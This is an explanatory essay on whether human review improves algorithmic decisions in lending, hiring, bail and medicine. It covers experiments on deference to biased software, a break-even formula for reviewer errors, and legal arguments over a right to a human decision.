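The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a program that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an imaginary loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict the results from characteristics such as age, education and income. One version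 also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The other, which they called fair, used neither.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory one. They earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told those with software which version they had and that the discriminatory one could lead them to discriminate.

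The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, when a coin toss would have matched them 50% of the time. They disregarded most of the advice rather than rubber-stamping it, but they followed the discriminatory software as often as the fair software and rated both as equally fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

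The software still influenced their choices. Without it, professionals somewhat favoured women, but male professionals reversed that preference when they used the version that favoured men. Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants, chose fewer of them after advice from the version that favoured Germans. The fair version removed the gender gap in male professionals' choices, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues also suspected that good advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but found no clear sign of that.

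Professionals with software did no better at picking applicants than those without it. In the lending task, the people they chose repaid 107 to 110 points on average. Strictly following the software would have brought 115 points with the fair version and 120 with the discriminatory one. The software's advantage may be overstated, because it graded the same 528 applicants whose results had trained it. Predicting a stranger's arithmetic from age and income is also an unusual task for a recruiter, who normally has a CV and an interview to go on.

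A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the design. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally well qualified. The candidates' names and student group memberships signalled their race. Participants decided first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they modelled on their 2024 tests of three AI systems.

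*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) found that people chose candidates of each race at about the same rate when they had no advice or neutral advice. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The task probably explains much of the gap between 55% and 90%. Equally qualified candidates give a reviewer no reason to depart from a recommendation, so the machine in effect settles every tie. Many real shortlists also have several acceptable people for each interview, and a biased program can do a lot of damage there without any reviewer noticing an error.

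### Overriding good advice

Reviewers also reject advice they should have taken. Judges in several American jurisdictions often receive a score estimating how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Green's review found that judges frequently override recommendations to release, which leaves more people in jail. Judges have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened the racial gap in detention. A judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, but that would explain the gap only if it happened more often with Black defendants.

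Reviewers can be selective even if they rarely override a machine. In an experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants followed an algorithm more readily when it predicted a high risk for a Black defendant or a low risk for a white one. Gaudeul and colleagues cite similar research on police officers, who tended to follow advice that matched their professional intuition. A reviewer like this corrects errors that contradict their expectations and keeps those that fit. Legal tests for real human involvement may miss the problem, because the reviewer has authority, reads the file and sometimes disagrees.

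### Green's critique of human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policies and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot do the job that all three approaches give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable.

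The argument for the second flaw starts with an agency that wants to use an algorithm and critics who object that it makes mistakes or is biased. The agency answers that an official will have the final say, and the objection loses its force. If the official cannot reliably spot the mistakes, the algorithm goes into use with faults that might otherwise have stopped it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public worried about its limits.

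Green finds the same contradiction in the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes, and telling judges to be careful does not improve the score.

How much this counts against a right to human review depends on what the agency would do without that right. If it would have dropped or repaired the tool, a weak safeguard does harm by keeping a bad tool in use. If it would have used the tool anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten helps some of the people affected. Agencies do sometimes drop tools, as Flint did with its pipe-finding tool under public pressure, but Green does not count the cases in which human oversight kept a tool in use that would otherwise have been dropped.

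Part of Green's critique is out of date. Green warned that any nominal human involvement might satisfy laws like Article 22, and no policy in the survey defined "meaningful" involvement. The Amsterdam appeal court has since refused to accept Uber's nominal reviewers as meaningful involvement, and California's privacy regulations specify what a reviewer must know and do. But neither sets how many errors a reviewer must catch, so neither answers Green's main objection. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and to get public approval.

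### When reviewers did catch errors

The obvious remedies, explanations and training, have a poor record. Studies in Green's review found that explaining a program's output to reviewers can make them trust it more even when it is wrong, and one found that people noticed fewer errors when they could see how a model worked. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, as the doctors in Pakistan also showed.

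Requiring reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the program's answer has worked better. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the algorithm's estimate were more accurate than those who saw it at the start or not at all. But Agudo's participants shifted towards the program's wrong assessment once they saw it. An organisation could guard against that by having a second person look at every case in which the first judgement and the program differ. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations about race.

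The best evidence from ordinary work comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, and nobody told the staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. The staff had talked to the person making the report and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not fit what they knew.

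## When human review reduces errors and when it adds them

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County caught some of their program's mistakes, but reviewers who can override wrong results can also override correct ones. Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. That depends on how often the program is wrong and how good the reviewers are.

### The break-even point

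Suppose a program gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision, corrects a share d of the program's errors and spoils a share w of its correct results. The errors that remain are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

final error = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × w

Review helps if the final error is smaller than e. For that, the corrections (e × d) must outnumber the spoiled results ((1 − e) × w), which gives this condition:

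d ÷ w > (1 − e) ÷ e

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer's chance of changing a wrong result, divided by their chance of changing a correct one, is greater than the number of correct results the program produces for each wrong one. A program that is wrong 15% of the time produces about 5.7 correct results for each error, so the reviewer must be more than 5.7 times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one.

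Suppose a lending program gets 15% of 10,000 applications wrong, and a bank employee corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct results, a ratio of 13.3. The employee corrects 600 of the 1,500 errors and spoils 255 of the 8,500 correct results, so the error rate falls from 15% to 11.55%.

Now the bank buys a better program that is wrong on only 5% of applications. The employee works exactly as before, correcting 200 of the 500 errors but also wrongly changing 3% of the 9,500 correct results, which adds 285 errors. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. This is an argument against having the employee review every file, though not against buying the new program, since the bank still makes far fewer errors than it did with the old one.

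| Program's error rate | Ratio d ÷ w needed | Errors corrected per 10,000 | Correct results spoiled per 10,000 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 600 | 255 | 11.55% |
| 10% | 9 | 400 | 270 | 8.70% |
| 7% | 13.3 | 280 | 279 | 6.99% |
| 5% | 19 | 200 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 99 | 40 | 297 | 3.57% |

This employee adds as many errors as they correct when the program is wrong about 7% of the time. This break-even rate probably changes as programs improve, because the remaining errors tend to be harder to spot and a reviewer who rarely finds one may stop looking.

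When a decision has only two possible results, such as granting or refusing a loan, human review reduces errors if more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right. A bank can therefore test its reviewers without knowing the program's error rate. It could have experienced staff re-examine 200 overridden files and count how often the reviewer was right.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a loan does twice as much harm as wrongly granting one, and the reviewer mostly corrects wrongful refusals, the required ratio halves. The employee in the example would then be worth having even with the better program, because 200 corrections that count double outweigh 285 spoiled results.

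### Why review on request does better

In the example, the employee reviewed every file, as under mandatory sign-off. The files of people who request a review are likely to contain more errors.

Suppose the better program again gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Of the people it treated wrongly, 40% ask for a review, as do 4% of the other 9,500. The same employee then reviews 200 wrong decisions and 380 correct ones. More than a third of the reviewed decisions are wrong, compared with one in twenty of all decisions. The employee corrects 80 of the errors and wrongly changes about 11 of the correct decisions, so total errors fall from 500 to about 431, or 4.3% of all decisions.

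Mandatory sign-off would leave 585 errors after 10,000 reviews, whereas review on request would leave 431 errors after 580 reviews. Applicants can help identify errors because they may know that the program has the wrong information, as a woman who paid off her debt years ago would. In this example, wrongly treated applicants are ten times as likely to request a review as other applicants, so the ratio the reviewer needs is a tenth as large. Review on request would reduce errors even if the program were wrong only 1% of the time.

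The result depends on some generous assumptions, the most important being that people with good cases ask for review more often. The Medicare Advantage figures suggest that they do. If 4% of people with good cases and 4% of people with bad ones asked, the 400 requests would contain only 20 errors. The employee would correct 8 of them but change 11 correct decisions to wrong ones, so review on request would add slightly more errors than it removed.

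The example also assumes that everyone affected by an error has a reason to complain. An applicant who gets a loan they cannot afford will not ask for a review. If 200 of the 500 errors are wrongful approvals, only 300 people can complain about a wrongful refusal, and the employee corrects 48 errors instead of 80. The final error rate is about 4.6%.

The reviewer's accuracy may also differ between the two arrangements. An applicant who sends a payslip or proof of repayment gives the reviewer information the program lacked, which should raise the share of errors corrected. But a reviewer who wants to close a complaint quickly may grant weak requests, which raises the share of correct results overturned.

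Even in the favourable version, 300 of the 431 remaining errors affect people who never asked for a review. Reviewers missed another 120 and introduced the other 11, so training reviewers would help only those 131 people.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

Some of the best evidence on real decisions comes from American bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used past cases to simulate letting an algorithm choose whom to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. In another, jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

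That result became a standard argument for using algorithms in court, but it came from comparing an algorithm alone with judges alone. Courts that adopted such tools let judges see the algorithm's recommendation and depart from it, so it is more useful to ask how good those departures are.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

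Some judges override a recommendation to detain simply because they want to jail fewer people, which doesn't show that they predict poorly. To separate policy preferences from predictive skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested.

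On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and nearly 70% overrode it no better than at random. A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to change a correct result as a wrong one, so d ÷ w is 1 and the reviewer reduces errors only if the program is wrong more than half the time.

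The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

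A court could not easily have picked the better judges in advance. Their politics and experience were similar to those of the other judges, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. A rule that gives every judge the same power to override the algorithm therefore gives it to many judges who do not improve on the algorithm, as well as the few who do.

These judges had little chance to learn anything new about the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is therefore strong evidence about mandatory sign-off based on a file, but weaker evidence about reviewers who read an applicant's own account of what went wrong or, like the Allegheny staff, have spoken to someone who knows the case.

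More public pressure did not improve the judges' choices. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Experiments on humans working with AI

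Bail judges might be unusually poor forecasters, so evidence from many tasks is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in mandatory sign-off.

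The researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results typically vary, to compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and sorting photographs. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

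The average combines opposite results. Pairing people with AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In two experiments with the same design, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on the other. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. When they had to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. The people identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made (63%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

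Most of that research involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly with older AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
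| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The pattern held when the technology changed, even though the two analyses share almost no studies. The comparison with AI alone is the less certain part of the 2026 result because it uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements. The experiments also varied so much that an average can't predict what will happen at a particular bank or hospital, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

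Organisations often defend human oversight by pointing out that people working with a program do better than people alone. That comparison is the right one if the alternative is to have staff decide everything again. If an organisation already has a working program and is deciding whether to add a reviewer, the relevant comparison is with the program alone, and there the experimental results are much less encouraging.

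In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled a different part of the task than when they did not divide the work. The studies in which they divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test.

### Trials with doctors

Medicine has some of the most careful trials, because researchers can write cases with known answers and assign doctors at random. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used conventional resources, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources.

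Doctors have since become better at using these models. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on how well language models give second opinions, describes two later trials. In one, also by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

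In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected a wrong answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right, and kept a correct answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

The values of d and w depend on both these figures and how often the doctor's first answer was right. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right on half of the cases the model gets wrong and three-quarters of those it gets right. At the experiment's rates, the doctor would correct about 32% of the model's errors and spoil about 9% of its correct answers. Having that doctor check every answer would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than about 22% of the time.

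Dratsch and colleagues came closer to measuring d directly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

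If a program is wrong on 5% of scans, a human reader reduces total errors only if they correct more of its mistakes than they introduce. At the rate inexperienced readers caught errors in the experiment, they could wrongly change no more than about 1 in 100 of the program's correct results. For very experienced readers, the limit is about 2 in 100. The experiment deliberately included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the rates may differ in daily work, but it suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

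A person reviewing a bad program's output may also do worse than a person deciding without a program. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When shown systematically biased AI predictions, the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than when unaided. A patient who gets a human review of a faulty program's result may therefore receive a worse decision than a clinician would have made alone.

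Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A generalist who checks such a system on every case needs very good judgement about when to disagree with it.

Written cases are easier for AI than clinical work because someone has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of medical practice. A doctor who examines the patient may know something the system does not, the same advantage the better bail judges had.

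### Job interviews by AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used a hiring experiment to test a different way of combining humans and AI. They worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with test scores, and decided whom to hire.

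Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

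The paper attributes the gain to consistency. Recruiters vary in what they ask and how well they follow up, so a good applicant can have a poor interview by chance. The AI covered more of the required topics and still responded to what each applicant said, which gave the recruiters better information. Applicants also reported gender discrimination less often after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%).

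About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that evidence from one company, one labour market and one kind of job is a narrow basis for predicting results elsewhere.

In this design, the AI gathered the information and recruiters made the decisions, so a law requiring a human decision-maker would allow it as long as the recruiters really considered each applicant. The experiment can't show whether the recruiters chose better than the AI would have, because the AI made no hiring decisions in any group.

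### Does the right protect worse decisions?

If programs make fewer errors than people, a right to a human decision may lead to worse decisions. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's version of this argument. Huq holds that someone treated badly by a flawed algorithm deserves "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". People's biases are hard to remove, while engineers can at least in principle correct a program's bias mathematically. On this view, a legal right to human decisions could keep agencies relying on worse human judgement and discourage them from improving their systems.

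Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together. Doctors who step in to correct it are therefore "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of medicine's thinking tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Vinod Khosla is an investor and his firm has posted the essay on its site, which is a reason to check the evidence. Experiments on humans working with AI do support much of the claim.

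The argument that human review adds errors is strongest against a right to opt out of an automated decision and have a human decide instead. Someone who opts out faces the human's error rate instead of the program's. If loan officers are wrong on 10% of applications and the program on 5%, an average applicant doubles the risk of a mistake by opting out. An applicant whose unusual history the program handles badly may still be better off with a person.

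The evidence is also strong against mandatory sign-off once a program is very accurate. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the program can still improve its results, because the break-even condition does not depend on how accurate the reviewer is when working alone. For example, a clerk who would get 30% of loan applications wrong without help, far more than the program, would still reduce its errors by overriding it only on seeing proof that a debt was repaid. Few of the experiments gave people such a strict rule, and many left them to rely on their own impressions when they disagreed with the AI.

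The argument against human review is weakest when review happens only on request, because the reviewer then sees mainly disputed refusals, often with new evidence. People can also accept the program's decision, and many are happy to deal with a machine. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants given the choice picked the AI interviewer.

Some of the replies from doctors concern more than accuracy. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks Emanuel and colleagues neglect what doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment.

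### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons require someone to know which decisions were wrong, and often nobody does. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether the defendant returns to court, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Banks face the same problem with loan applicants they refuse, and employers with candidates they reject.

Assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released can change the conclusion about whether judges do better than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they had simply assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of their judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

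The researchers narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly all the defendants below a given risk score. Because of the random assignment, the behavior of those defendants shows roughly how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers estimated the behavior of the remaining defendants by extending the trend across judges. The results held up under several ways of doing this, but the estimate still depends on the trend continuing.

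A bank could collect the missing information by lending to a small random sample of the people its program would refuse and recording who repays. It would lose money on some of those loans, but it would learn how many good customers the program turns away. Without such a test, the program's defenders and critics are both guessing at the error rate that the calculation depends on.

### Accuracy at the wrong task

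A program can also accurately predict something slightly different from what the decision is about. The bail algorithm counts a new arrest as misconduct, but an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A judge who discounts a high score for this reason may be right about the person but still count as a bad reviewer in the data.

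Angelova and colleagues dealt with part of this objection. They found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which do not depend on police patrols, and when they counted only new arrests for violent offences. The law in that city also allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the algorithm and the judges had the same task. Judges may lawfully weigh several aims when sentencing, so the same comparison would be unfair to them.

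In hiring, the measure matches the aim less closely. Staying in a job for a month is a sensible measure of success for a company that loses many new recruits in their first weeks, but it is of little use to an employer looking for people who will run a department in ten years. If the program predicts the wrong thing, reviewers who override it for good reasons appear to add errors, and the bank or employer may remove the only people who noticed the problem.

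### One program, the same mistake everywhere

Two systems with the same error rate can harm people very differently. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their loan officers make mistakes independently, all three will refuse the same good applicant only 1 time in 8,000. If the banks all use the same program and the same data, they refuse the same people, and 1 good applicant in 20 cannot borrow from any of them. This is a concern where many lenders buy one company's score, as in the SCHUFA case.

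Human mistakes overlap too, since loan officers may share training and prejudices. The weaker judges in the bail study tended to give too much weight to the same facts, such as an address outside the state. Still, copies of one program will make exactly the same mistake about the same person, which 62 judges are unlikely to do.

A human reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined humans and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because humans and AI make different errors that cancel each other out. This is consistent with the experiments in which adding a person made the AI's results worse, because in most of those the person saw the AI's answer before making the final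 choice, so the two opinions were not independent.

Shared programs therefore strengthen the case for review on request. Suppose three banks reject an applicant because of the same faulty score. If she asks each bank for a review and each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of spotting the mistake, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. That chance is much lower if the reviewers only check the score against the same wrong record that produced it.

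A shared program also has an advantage over 62 judges, because its maintainers can correct a mistake for everyone at once. But they can do this only if the bank tells them what the reviewer found. If the bank corrects one file and leaves the program alone, everyone else with the same problem will have to ask for a review too.

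## Reasons for wanting a human decision besides accuracy

Even if a bank's program made fewer mistakes than its staff, some applicants would still want a person to decide. They may feel that a program can't respect or listen to them, that it won't explain its decision or make an exception, or that nobody is accountable for what it does.

Huq examines reasons like these one at a time and concludes that none justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq writes about decisions by American public bodies, on matters such as bail and welfare, but most of the arguments also apply to banks and employers. Accuracy is the easiest reason to dismiss. Huq notes that American law does not guarantee anyone a correct result but requires a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level, which a machine will often do better than a person.

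### Dignity

People often complain that a machine treats them as a set of data. Huq doubts that a human decision respects people more, and he distrusts the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in five senses. A woman applying for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. She avoids this if a program makes the decision. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, say it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Most applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment also picked the AI interviewer when they had the choice.

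Human decisions can humiliate people, but that doesn't mean people who find it humiliating to deal with a program are mistaken. Some people would rather have a human decide and others a program, so dignity is a better argument for letting people choose than for banning automated decisions. Under a ban, someone who would rather not face a stranger has to do so, unless an exception applies.

### Being heard

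Research on how people judge decision-making processes offers two explanations for why they want to be heard (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). A hearing can correct mistakes, and it can show people that they count.

Huq finds little support in American law for a right to take part in decisions for its own sake. Criminal defendants may choose their lawyer, but the lawyer speaks for them. Those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules and may find the trial as baffling as an algorithm. Still, choosing a spokesperson is a way of being heard, and someone refused by a program may not have one.

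A stronger argument is that people know things about themselves that are missing from the program's data. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance after an automated check wrongly flagged her, could have explained the error. Huq replies that people with bad cases will appeal too. Wealth and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. The law also often fixes in advance which facts count. If the speed limit is 50 miles an hour, a driver's good reasons for doing 60 make no difference. If a program leaves out a relevant fact, its owner should add that fact for everybody, and correcting cases one at a time may delay that.

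These replies are weaker against Taylor's case than they look. The Medicare Advantage figures suggest that people with good cases do appeal more often, although Huq may well be right about wealth. The check was wrong about Taylor, so she was not asking for an exception to the rule. Fixing the system later would not have given her housing when she needed it.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual right to challenge AI decisions in the United States. Recent proposals there had concentrated on regulating whole systems in advance, and they want the right in addition to such regulation. They sort existing schemes by whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or gives people a claim to a particular result. A precise procedural rule might require a bank to answer a challenge within 30 days, while a rule about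 results might require it to delete any debt it cannot prove.

Neither duty requires a human to make the new decision. Article 22(3) lists the right to contest a decision separately from the right to obtain human intervention. Brazilian law already allows a program to review decisions, which can be enough when the mistake comes from an incorrect record.

### Receiving reasons

Huq answers the demand for reasons by pointing out that governments often act without giving any. The US Supreme Court, for example, can refuse to hear a case without explaining why. Huq adds that people choose a decision-making program's aim and data, so reasons for its decisions exist before it processes any application, and officials cannot easily rewrite them afterwards.

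Those early choices might explain why a bank takes missed payments into account, but an applicant wants to know why it refused her. Software can often tell her, for example, that she would have got the loan without the old debt. It is less helpful for judging whether a reason is a good one. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) points out that algorithms find correlations and that the people who design or use them rarely ask why the correlations exist. A program might truthfully report that it marked someone down for a career break, but somebody at the bank still has to judge whether that is fair.

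### Predictions and accusations

Some people object when an organisation judges them by statistics about people like them. Huq explores this objection with the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence about that moment, whereas the owner, who is out, can only guess blue from the odds. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner's wrong guess needs no special explanation, but the friend's mistake may mean something is wrong with her eyesight.

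Huq thinks a bet of this kind is good enough for a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return to court, but that blame is different. If an employer dismissed workers because most people with their shift pattern steal, workers would lose their jobs whether or not they stole, so the policy would not deter theft. Huq gives this argument limited weight because governments mostly use such programs for predictions, a program can also use evidence about the individual, and deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's.

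But many of the cases that have led to complaints involve accusations, such as those against the Uber drivers and the Dutch parents. An honest driver does not want to lose work because their trips resemble a cheat's. They need the company to examine evidence about their own trips and listen to their explanation.

### Mercy and unusual cases

A person may accept that a rule went against them and still want a human to decide, in the hope of an exception. Huq replies that mercy is a discretionary favour, so nobody can have a right to it. Discretion can also do harm. In 2005 the US Supreme Court decided that federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

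People have no right to mercy, but they can reasonably ask that someone with the power to grant it look at their case. Solove and Matsumi give a broader reason for keeping that power in human hands: many decisions about people have competing aims. A college could be consistent by admitting students on grades and test scores alone, but it would miss applicants with unusual experience, and it may also want a varied class. Criminal sentences have no correct length, whereas a guilty verdict is either correct or not. A program can try to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but it cannot settle how much that risk should count, and a precise-looking score may distract a court from that question.

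Solove and Matsumi also wrote that machines could not make value judgements and were bad at following instructions to be inconsistent. Language models can now read an applicant's essay and argue for an exception, so this part of their case is weaker now. But better software does not settle who is entitled to decide how much the risk of reoffending should count. Solove and Matsumi are equally sceptical of adding a human reviewer to an automated process, because people tend to defer to the result, so their argument favours having people make such decisions from the start.

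Huq agrees that machines should not make decisions that have an ethical element or where there is nothing measurable to predict. Critics say a teacher's contribution to pupils' learning can't be measured, for example. Huq disagrees with Solove and Matsumi about how many decisions are like that. Huq treats bail and welfare largely as matters of prediction and fact, while Solove and Matsumi think values other than accuracy matter even in credit scoring.

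Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, worries instead that people who stop making moral and political decisions will become worse at making them. Huq considers similar benefits to society, such as human discretion letting the law develop, but argues that an individual right is a poor way to secure them because it depends on who happens to use it. This is convincing, because a society that fears losing its judgement would do better to reserve some decisions for people than to wait for somebody to opt out.

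### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a program is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a bank lends to 100 people, and the program estimated that each had a 20% risk of default. The program is calibrated at that score if about 20 of them default, but if 35 do, it underestimated the risk.

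Huq uses the term more broadly to mean a program that does not rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets common industry performance standards. The program should also respect fair process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail to later work.

These additions matter because a perfectly calibrated program can still treat groups very differently. For example, a program might give every applicant a risk of either 10% or 40%, be exactly right about both, and refuse everyone at 40%. Each district below has 100 applicants.

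| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 40% risk, all refused | 20 | 60 |
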